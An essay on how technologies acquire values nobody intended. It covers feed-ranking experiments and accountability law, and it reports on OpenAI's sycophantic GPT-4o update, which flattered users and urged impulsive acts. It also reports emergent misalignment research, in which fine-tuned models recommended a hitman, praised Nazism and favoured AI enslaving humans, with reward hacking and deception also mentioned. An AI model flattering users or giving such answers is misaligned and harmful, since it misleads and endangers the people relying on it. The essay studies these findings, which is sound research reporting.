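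Milli and colleagues next listed the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. This list was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less criticism of the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents hardly fell. A platform that gave users what they asked for might therefore reduce anger in the feed but also show them fewer tweets from the other side. The team had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so there may have been too few civil posts from opponents for people to request. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the list became much less hostile without including more tweets from the reader's own side.

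The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit also covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether a worse opinion of the other side lasts beyond the survey.

### Changing the feed and measuring the reader

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, looked for longer-lasting effects in an experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds, so the researchers did not need the company's help. A language model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged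 posts lower in some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The changes are small, and their confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first). But they happened within a week, and Piccardi and colleagues compare them with about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, although this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

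The rearranged feeds had no statistically significant effect on how often people visited, liked or reposted. If that holds in larger studies, platforms could reduce hostility without losing much engagement, and Zuckerberg's worry about a trade-off would have been exaggerated. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest drop in engagement, which would matter to a company that sells its users' attention to advertisers.

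The experiment also complicates the idea that insults rank highly because they draw comments. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but political posts flagged as hostile drew no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranking may therefore spread hostility mostly by spreading political posts, a third of which were flagged on the participants' feeds.

Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking they had built themselves, so their study shows that a feed's content can affect feelings, but not how X's own ranking affects people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's ranking in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately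 measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and moved political opinions to the right. People who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

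One explanation for this asymmetry is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many by news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. They would still follow those accounts after switching it off, so the activists' posts would appear in their chronological feed too.

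In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. If the effects of a ranking outlast it, an experiment that only switches it off would miss them, so this result may not show, as many people thought, that ranking does little harm. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The two studies also covered different platforms in different years.

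The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone intended the shift to the right. Elon Musk, who has strong political views, had by then owned the company for more than six months. However, Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study that found a tilt towards right-wing content after Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, under different owners. A ranking that rewards replies could favour one side simply because that side's posts provoked more of them. An investigator would need the company's internal records to find out, as with the airlines' reservation systems.

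There is less evidence that recommenders shut their users into filter bubbles, the example philosophers use as a test case. Studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube have found little sign of such bubbles, and people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere. There is better evidence that engagement ranking promotes hostility than that it isolates users. In the audit of Twitter, what users asked for was narrower than what the algorithm gave them.

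### A chatbot that flattered its users

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes text, whereas a ranking program chooses among posts that people wrote. Training can therefore shape the model's tone, advice and honesty. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of text, then train it on examples of good answers. Finally, the model writes answers, other programs score them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. These scores, called reward signals, play the same role in training as engagement points do in a feed.

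On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The company wanted the model's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

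Four days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the company's early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

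Adding users' thumbs-up ratings to a chatbot's training can make it favour flattery, even if the main training signal still favours honesty. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to leave his job and sell homemade candles. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If thumbs-up count for half as much as the main signal, the honest answer totals 1.05 and the flattering one 1.15, so training favours flattery. The order reverses once thumbs-up have more than a quarter of the main signal's weight.

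OpenAI's designers had already identified flattery as a disvalue, and their written guidelines explicitly discouraged it. They missed it in the update because their automated tests, which gave good results, did not track flattery specifically. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, so they had foreseen the problem in general terms.

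The case suggests that asking users for their opinions is not enough to fix engagement ranking, because it also matters when a platform asks and what it asks about. A thumbs-up is a user's stated opinion of an answer, but she gives it within seconds, before she has acted on the advice. The man with the candles may feel differently about the flattering answer in a year.

Honesty in GPT-4o is close to van de Poel's idea of a disembodied value, because an earlier version of the model served honesty better and an adaptive process then moved the model away from it. However, engineers prompted this change by altering the rewards and starting the training, and users unknowingly influenced it through their ratings. As with Facebook, the adaptation involved both people and the machine.

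### Narrow training with broad effects

The makers of GPT-4o could see afterwards why rewarding approval had produced flattery, but in another set of experiments the link between what researchers trained and what they got was much harder to guess. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer contained a security flaw that no comment pointed out. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

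The researchers also asked it questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained of boredom, one answer suggested looking for expired medicines that might make them woozy. When a user was tired of her husband, another recommended a hitman. Other answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. Across eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with none of the original model's. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the figure was about 50 per cent.

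Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. In this field, a model is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with what its developers want or with human values more generally. The researchers intended the model to write insecure code, but they had not trained it to recommend hitmen.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so further training alone does not explain it. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not produce it either when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security. Only the apparent purpose of the answer differed, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned the intent the examples seemed to express, which was to secretly harm the person asking.

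Later work points to a possible mechanism. Language models represent related ideas as patterns of numerical activity. In a study described by Betley and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found that training on insecure code strengthened a pattern associated with a "toxic persona", which then became active when the model answered unrelated questions. Training may strengthen this general pattern because doing so is an easy way to make the narrow behaviour more likely. Other researchers have produced broad misbehaviour by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and examples of "reward hacking", in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task.

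Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had not been trained to behave as an assistant, and it too gave harmful answers. The effect therefore does not depend on the safety training that companies add. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A company that adapts another company's model seems to start with tendencies it did not choose and may not know about.

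### How firm the finding is

The rates of harmful answers depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Betley and colleagues had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and counted those beyond a cut-off. They found more harmful answers when they asked for replies formatted as computer code, similar to the training examples. They caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

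*Position* (2026), a paper that asks for stronger evidence in research of this kind, fine-tuned models on harmless data that expressed unusual tastes, one set aesthetic and the other scatological. By the usual cut-offs, 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned, about as many as some studies had reported after training on malicious data. This weakens explanations that rely on evil intent in the training examples, at least where the rates are low. The result less easily explains the 20 per cent rate in GPT-4o, though rates from different models are hard to compare. It also suggests that a company could not prevent misalignment just by screening its training data for malice.

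Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the misbehaviour, and at first about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove it and to protect the model from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick improvement largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misbehave again. The result casts doubt on how easily developers can reverse the effect, and on any study that did not check for such superficial differences. It does not undermine the basic observation that narrow training can have broad effects.

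*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) reported tests of eight models with 13 sets of fine-tuning data. Susceptibility to misalignment varied widely and had no clear relation to a model's size, whereas Betley and colleagues had found higher rates in more capable models. Deception rose more consistently than other kinds of misbehaviour. Two models with the same overall rate could differ in how they misbehaved, and a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. Fine-tuning also made all the models less coherent, so some of the bad answers may reflect damaged competence as much as a change in what the model tends to promote.

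### Whether a model has values in the sense that a dike does

People may mean different things by "value" when they say that a dike embodies safety and that a chatbot has bad values. Gabriel and Ghazavi think we can ask whether an AI system is compassionate, meaning whether it is disposed to act compassionately across a wide variety of circumstances. They think this question makes little sense for a car, about which we can at most ask whether somebody designed it compassionately. They also follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that we understand AI systems best by treating them as agents with goals, whereas we can understand a hammer from its mechanism or design.

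Van de Poel argues that artificial agents can embody values, as dikes and other artefacts can, because people design them. Unlike dikes, artificial agents can adapt, but in his view they have no intentions, and what they do has causes rather than reasons. Humans have values and can put them into things, but they cannot embody values because nobody designed them.

A dike's safety is also a standing disposition, since calling a dike safe means that it would hold in a storm that may never come. An engineer supports this with claims about many possible water levels. One difference between a model and a dike is the range of situations their dispositions cover. A dike holds back water in a few kinds of weather, while a chatbot answers questions about marriages, medicines and computer code, and training it in one of these areas can change its behaviour in the others.

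The experiment in which users asked for insecure code offers better evidence of a difference in kind. The same code affected the model's later behaviour differently depending on the purpose that the conversation gave it, whereas a dike holds back the same water whatever its builders intended. A description of the model that mentions purposes thus predicted something that a list of its outputs would have missed. This is the kind of success that Dennett's approach requires, and it does not depend on whether the model is conscious or understands anything.

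However, saying that a model has values suggests a consistency across its behaviour that may not exist. If a person recommends a hitman to a stranger, we expect them to be cruel in other ways too. The varied profiles in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* show that one bad tendency in a model is an unreliable guide to which others it has. The influence of wording and format in the other studies also suggests inconsistency, since a tendency that appears mainly when the answer must be in computer code is unlike what we usually call a value.

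Part of the disagreement comes from using "value" in two senses. In this field, a value is something there is reason to regard as good, and both a dike and a model can promote or damage values in this sense. The flattering GPT-4o, for example, was bad for honesty whatever went on inside it. But when people speak of "the model's values", they often mean what the model pursues, which is closer to what a person considers important in life. A dike pursues nothing, and whether a model pursues a goal depends on how well assuming that goal predicts its behaviour. The answer may differ between models and between goals.

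If a technology can embody only values its designers aimed at, the model that recommended a hitman does not embody the disvalue of cruelty, because nobody aimed at cruelty. This conclusion is harder to accept for a trained model than for a bridge or a recommender, because nobody chose most of what a trained model does. A bridge's designers at least choose its height, even if they overlook the effects. Counting only what designers aimed at would exclude much of a trained model's behaviour, good and bad, from an account of its values.

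## Who answers for values nobody intended

When a harm comes to light, the people who built the system often reply that nobody intended it. In several of the cases described so far they would be right. The makers of the hospital algorithm did not set out to pass over sick black patients, and the organisers of the residency match in 1951 had nothing against married doctors. As an argument, the reply has two premises and a conclusion:

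1. The designers did not intend the effect.
2. People answer only for what they intend.
3. Therefore the designers do not answer for the effect.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is often true, but people also call effects "unintended" when somebody clearly foresaw them. The second is false in ordinary morality and in much of the law.

### Why plans have results nobody expected

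In his 1936 essay, Robert Merton gave five reasons why purposive action has results that people do not anticipate:

- *Ignorance*: people lack the knowledge they need. Finding out takes time and effort, so they often have to act on incomplete information.
- *Error*: people misjudge the situation, or repeat something that worked before without checking that circumstances are the same.
- *Immediate interest*: people want one result so badly that they don't consider the others.
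- *Basic values*: people act because a value seems to require it, and don't ask what will follow. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which made believers rich and so weakened the austerity it demanded.
- *Self-defeating prediction*: a public forecast changes the behaviour it describes. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and Merton thought this idea helped them to organise, which slowed the process.

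Merton wanted to explain surprises, not assign blame, but the reasons he gave excuse people to very different degrees. Designers have a good excuse if they could not have known about an effect, but a poor one if they missed information within reach because they thought only about the launch date. His point about predictions matters for any system that ranks or scores people. Facebook's staff could not have said in 2018 exactly how political parties would respond to the new formula, but they could be fairly sure parties would respond.

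### From "unanticipated" to "unintended"

Merton's title referred to "unanticipated" consequences, but most later writers have used "unintended" instead. In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) follow the policy analyst Frank de Zwart in arguing that this change did some damage, because treating the two words as synonyms leaves no name for effects that people foresaw and did not want but accepted anyway.

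Parvin and Pollock describe a conversation between a feminist scholar and a colleague who admires "smart city" traffic control, in which a central computer could clear the road for ambulances. The scholar mentions mass surveillance, the danger that one breakdown would spread across the city, the environmental harm from the sensors, and the long wait a patient may face at the hospital. He replies that there are always unintended consequences and considers the matter closed.

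She has just told him about these effects, so he can hardly call them unforeseen. He can use the phrase to accept her facts without acting on them. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick": the speaker admits the wider effects but claims power over only a small part of the world. In the conversation, he treats surveillance as a problem for policymakers and waiting times as a matter for another budget.

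The conversation is a composite of several that the two had over the years, so it illustrates how people can use the phrase but not how often they do. The enthusiast has a point that a traffic engineer cannot shorten the queue in an emergency department, and nobody could design anything if every designer had to solve every neighbouring problem. This excuses him from fixing the hospital, but not from answering for the surveillance, which would come from the system he is recommending.

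Langdon Winner described the same habit when he called such effects "not not intended", because nobody tried to prevent them. One of his examples in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is city noise, which people could have anticipated and limited before it became a danger to health.

Winner suggests that because everyone knows technology does more than its makers intend, the extra effects have become part of the makers' intentions. This stretches the word "intention" too far. A company that expects surprises in general does not intend any particular one, though it does have a reason to look for them.

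Some effects are impossible to foresee, as Winner accepts. Pascal could not have guessed what people would do with calculating machines. But designers can't use this excuse once an effect is known. The researchers who trained a model to write insecure code could hardly have guessed that it would recommend a hitman. They have since published the result, so a company that now trains a model on similar data and tests only its programming ability can't say the risk was unforeseeable.

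### What people answer for besides their intentions

A driver who looks down at her phone and hits a cyclist can still be to blame, even though she did not intend to hit anyone. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame to explain why. On this account, people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. Intending harm is only one kind of fault. Designers may also have to act when they were not at fault.

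| Ground for answering | What the designers knew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | They aimed at the effect, as a goal or as a means | Airlines that ranked their own flights first |
| Foresight | They expected the effect and went ahead | Facebook in 2020, when it weighed anger against engagement |
| Negligence | They did not expect it, but reasonable care would have revealed it | The drawing of banknotes that looked like a hand |
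| Duty to repair | They could not have known at the time, but they know now | The residency match once many couples began to apply |

Going ahead despite a foreseen harm can be acceptable. Pakistani officials knew that fingerprint checks carried risks, and accepted them so that women would control their own money. But people who knowingly impose a risk must justify it to those who bear it, and saying they didn't intend the harm is not enough.

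Negligence depends on how much care is reasonable. American lawyers often explain this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a bank could spend $5,000 to test its cash machine instructions on 30 recipients. If the instructions are useless, recipients will lose a total of $400,000 in bribes and missed payments. If the chance of this is one in four, the expected loss is $100,000, so skipping the test is negligent. It would still be negligent if the chance were one in 50, because the expected loss of $8,000 would be more than the cost of the test.

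The formula puts a price on exclusion, which many people will dislike. It also requires a probability for each effect, and designers have no estimate for effects they have never considered. But simple user tests cost so little that a rough guess is often enough to decide whether to run them.

Following the rules or the usual practice is not a complete defence either. According to *Technology in Society*, a textbook chapter for engineers, British regulations required the Titanic to have lifeboat places for only about a quarter of the people it could hold, because regulators had not foreseen ships of that size. In 1932 an American court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them, reasoning that a whole industry may fall short of reasonable care. The hospital algorithm's makers followed an industry benchmark that rewarded accurate predictions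 of cost. They deserve less blame than a company that ignored a standard check, but someone could still ask whether the benchmark was good enough.

The duty to repair is forward-looking and does not depend on past fault. Van de Poel's duty to redesign is one example. It falls on whoever can change the system, even if they had no part in building it.

### Knowledge that comes too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that limits how much care at the start can achieve. People can change a technology easily while it is new, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is hard to change. Winner had already noticed that people cannot organise politically against an effect until they know it threatens them, and that by then it has often taken hold. He called the resulting politics "barndoor closure",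 after the saying about shutting the barn door once the horses have left.

The dilemma partly excuses early designers, but less so for software than for bridges. The company behind the hospital algorithm removed most of the measured bias by changing what the program predicted. Netscape could have blocked third-party cookies by changing one default, and Koen Holtman had warned about tracking before most of the industry depended on it. By 1997 the obstacle was the advertising business that relied on the cookies. A company that says it is too late to redesign a program may only mean that the change would lose somebody money.

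Technologies can also change the standards by which people judge them. *Technology in Society* describes a second version of the dilemma, which the philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek put forward in 2019. Designers start with one set of values, but a technology may change those values before designers learn its social effects. For example, most live music venues banned photographs before most people had a phone with a camera. Video doorbells now raise the question of how much privacy people can expect on their own property.

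A designer who waits long enough may therefore find that few people still object. The lack of objections would be a good defence if people had found better reasons for caring less about privacy, but not if they had merely given up hope of keeping it.

### Many hands

Even if somebody was at fault, outsiders may be unable to find out who. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. She and her co-authors brought the list up to date in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*:

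- *Many hands*: no single person in a company makes all the decisions, several teams write different parts of a program, and the program relies on other programs and on hardware.
- *Bugs*: developers describe errors as inevitable, so nobody asks whether more care would have prevented them.
- *The computer as scapegoat*: people blame the machine, which cannot bear blame any more than a bullet can.
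- *Ownership without liability*: companies own the software but deny responsibility for what it does, usually in terms that users have to accept.

Machine learning has strengthened these barriers. Suppose one company trains a general language model, a second adapts it to screen job applications, and a third uses it to hire staff. If the adapted model marks down older applicants, the first company may truthfully say that it never meant the model for hiring, the second that it inherited the problem, and the third that it bought the product in good faith.

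Errors are also easier to excuse when everyone expects some. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that should be right 94 per cent of the time. Its developers can say every mistake was expected if it performs as promised, and call the shortfall a bug if it does worse.

The average can also hide a consistent bias. If nine patients in ten have light skin and the program is correct for 96 per cent of them, it can be correct for only 76 per cent of patients with dark skin and still reach 94 per cent overall. The developers would have kept their promise, even though the error rate for patients with dark skin would be six times as high.

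In some cases of many hands, somebody was careless and better records would reveal who. In others, everybody took reasonable care and the harm came from the way their work combined, so an investigation will find no culprit. For those cases, it is better to decide beforehand who must answer. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, which can question them, judge them and perhaps impose penalties. Cooper and colleagues point out that the person who must answer need not have caused the harm. Lawmakers may choose whoever has the money to pay or is best placed to explain what happened.

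It can be unfair to make a manager answer for a system she cannot control. Accountability works best when whoever answers for a system can also change it, and a company usually has far more power to do that than any one of its engineers.

### Unequal results without a motive

American law has dealt with unintended discrimination since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required new applicants for its better jobs to have a high-school diploma and pass two general tests. In 1960, 34 per cent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of its black men. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the black workers because the company had not shown that the requirements were related to ability to do the jobs.

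Lawyers call such an effect disparate impact. In employment cases, workers must first show that a particular practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the workers can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

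Federal agencies have used a rule of thumb for the first step. If 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 black applicants pass a test, the black applicants' pass rate is 0.6 of the white applicants' rate. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

The doctrine of disparate impact suits automated systems because plaintiffs do not have to prove what a programmer intended. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software helps employers screen candidates. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed.

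Federal enforcement has weakened since then. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Supporters argue that employers who fear lawsuits over statistics will hire by race to avoid them. This is a danger if a statistic alone is enough to win, but employers can defend a test that predicts good work. Workers can still bring cases themselves under the employment statute, which neither measure repealed.

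### Foreseeable use in European law

European product law relies heavily on what a maker could reasonably have foreseen. Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required consumer products to be safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The AI Act of 2024 has a similar concept, reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess the risks of such misuse. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

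Van de Poel and Kroes left open how far designers may decide what counts as proper use, and the idea of foreseeable use helps with this problem. By this standard, a maker cannot protect itself with a use plan that it knows many people will be unable to follow. A bank with customers who cannot read, for example, would have to plan for them.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove fault, whether carelessness or intent to harm. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

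Several of the directive's rules address the barriers Nissenbaum described. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. A maker also remains liable for defects caused by software updates it controls.

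A company can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence is a legal form of the argument that some effects are unforeseeable. The test is what anybody knew, not just what the company's own staff had considered.

For unintended values, the directive's main limit is that it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves, so a person whom a defective program tracks or unfairly turns down for a job must rely on other laws.

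### The social media trials of 2026

Thousands of American lawsuits accuse social media companies of harming young people through the design of their products. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs have concentrated on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In March 2026, in the first case to go to trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

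The plaintiffs in these cases say the companies designed their platforms to encourage compulsive use, which the companies deny. Even if the plaintiffs are right, a company could aim to keep teenagers scrolling without aiming to make them ill. Jurors can find a company liable for negligence without deciding whether it intended the illness, if they find that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the harm.

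The later test cases have produced settlements instead of verdicts. The next two plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with both plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. One verdict under appeal is weak evidence of how other juries would judge these designs. The settlements do not prove fault, because companies may settle to avoid cost and publicity.

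State governments have obtained larger sums. In August, Meta settled with nearly every state and agreed to change how its platforms work for teenagers. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts the amount at $17 billion, and ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) puts it at up to $18 billion.

New Mexico had already won its own case against Meta, but it had argued that Meta knowingly harmed children, so the case is not an example of liability without foresight. A jury's findings in March led to a penalty of $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, an order that comes close to a legally enforced duty to repair.

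According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook accountability, the obligation to explain oneself. The states' settlement with Meta ended a federal trial in Oakland in its second week, when Mark Zuckerberg was still likely to testify. Meta will pay the states and change its products, but its managers did not have to explain to that jury what they had known about the harm and why they had accepted it.

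## Methods for narrowing the gap and how well they work

Courts usually act after someone has been harmed, but designers have methods for finding harms earlier. The best known is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington have developed since the mid-1990s. They want engineers to treat values such as privacy as design criteria from the start, alongside reliability and efficiency. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 methods that researchers invented or heavily adapted for this purpose.

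### How value sensitive design works

Designers carry out three kinds of investigation and move back and forth between them:

- *Conceptual*: they work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what each value means.
- *Empirical*: they use interviews, surveys and experiments to learn what people think and do.
- *Technical*: they study how the features of a technology help or hinder a value, and then design features that serve it.

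The conceptual work includes listing direct stakeholders, who use the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. Designers of medical records systems, for example, have often thought about doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers, and too little about the patients whose records the systems hold. Almost anyone might count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues give priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat.

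They illustrate this with a project on offices without windows. Peter Kahn, Friedman and others covered an office window with a large screen showing live video of the plaza and fountain outside, to see whether the view would improve workers' health, mood and creativity. When they listed the stakeholders, they found a group the screen was not meant to serve, the people who crossed the plaza and appeared on screen without knowing. The researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, and this was true whether the video would be shown nearby or in Tokyo, and to one person or millions.

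### From a passer-by's harm to a requirement

Suppose a woman crosses the plaza at the same time every evening. A design team could get from her situation to a requirement in five steps:

1. *Harm*: a stranger in the office could learn her routine and wait for her.
2. *Values*: the harm concerns her privacy and her physical safety.
3. *Definition*: Friedman and colleagues define privacy as a claim to determine what information about oneself others can get. A picture of an unidentifiable figure gives away little, so the main problem is that someone could recognise her.
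4. *Conflict*: a blank screen would protect her but do nothing for the workers. Friedman and colleagues advise treating such a conflict as a constraint on the design, and not as a choice between the two values.
5. *Requirement*: the workers must be able to see the plaza without being able to recognise anyone in it, and the system must not store any pictures.

An engineer still needs a numerical limit on resolution. A European standard for video surveillance suggests about 125 pixels per metre for recognising a familiar person. If the team sets a limit of 60 pixels per metre, a picture 1,920 pixels wide must cover a width of at least 32 metres at the nearest point where people walk. The team should then ask the woman's colleagues to look for her on the screen, because they might recognise her by her walk or a red coat even at that resolution.

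To look further ahead, the team could write a value scenario, a short story set in a future where the technology is common. In this story, every building on the square has such a screen. A landlord starts saving the video in case of insurance claims, and a man who works upstairs asks to see when his former wife leaves work. The team might conclude that a "do not record" setting would be too weak, because the landlord could change it, and choose equipment that cannot record at all.

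### Uses that nobody imagined

In *Ethics and technology design*, the philosopher Anders Albrechtslund (2007) uses the same office screen to criticise the approach. He argues that designers who promise a comprehensive account of a technology's values must assume that people will use it more or less as intended. He calls this the "positivist problem". Because people find new uses for things, he thinks designers can anticipate some effects but never predict them all.

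The screen raises few new worries as long as it works only as a window, since passers-by already accept that people look out of windows. The problems come from functions that video adds, such as storing and enlarging pictures, and Albrechtslund suggests removing them. He also warns that people may check a product less carefully if they believe an ethical design method has made it safe.

This is a serious problem for any method that begins with stated values, because a team that sets out to serve health and creativity will naturally test for those. However, the office screen fits Albrechtslund's argument poorly, because Friedman's group found the privacy problem themselves by asking who else the screen would affect. Listing indirect stakeholders can therefore expose some unintended disvalues before release. It works best for people designers can picture, and less well for uses that depend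 on later inventions or a change of owner.

Albrechtslund's remedy is for designers to imagine as many uses as they can, which is close to the purpose of value scenarios. Friedman and colleagues also accept that unanticipated values often emerge after release, and recommend building systems that are easy to change. The programmers of UrbanSim, the city simulator, kept the component models separate and stored results in a database so that they could add a new measure without rewriting the rest. The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "comprehensive", which Friedman and colleagues used in their early definition of the approach. The 2017 survey uses "systematic" instead, a more modest claim that a design team can meet.

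### Who writes the list of values

Friedman and colleagues offer designers a list of 13 values that often matter in computing, including privacy, trust, autonomy, courtesy and calmness. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argued in 2009 that such a list can steer researchers towards the values on it and away from those of the people they are studying. They wanted researchers to begin with fieldwork and identify local values from it. In 2012 Alan Borning, who had helped develop value sensitive design, and Michael Muller made a related criticism of the method. They proposed that its supporters make more modest claims about universal values, explain the context each list came from, and make clear in their publications whether participants or researchers are speaking.

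The defenders reply that the list is a prompt and that they said from the start it was incomplete. They claim that only some values are universal, and only in the abstract. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, protect some forms of privacy through conventions rather than separate rooms. This answers the charge that the list is dogmatic but does not fully answer Le Dantec's point, because a prompt still influences what people look for, especially when they are short of time.

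JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015) make a more radical criticism in *Values as Hypotheses*, arguing that designers should not settle what a value means before applying it to a design. They draw on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people test moral ideas by acting on them. The same value may help in one situation and do harm in another, so designers should treat it as a hypothesis about what a particular situation requires.

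Friedman and colleagues describe an interview that shows how this might work. An elderly person considering a home video system might not mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but not want them to know who the visitors are. A designer could hypothesize that reporting each visit but hiding the visitor's identity would respect her privacy. Suppose the designer tries this for a month, and the family phones after every visit to ask who came. The system would have hidden the visitors' names but failed to protect her privacy. The designer might then have the system report only that she had company that week.

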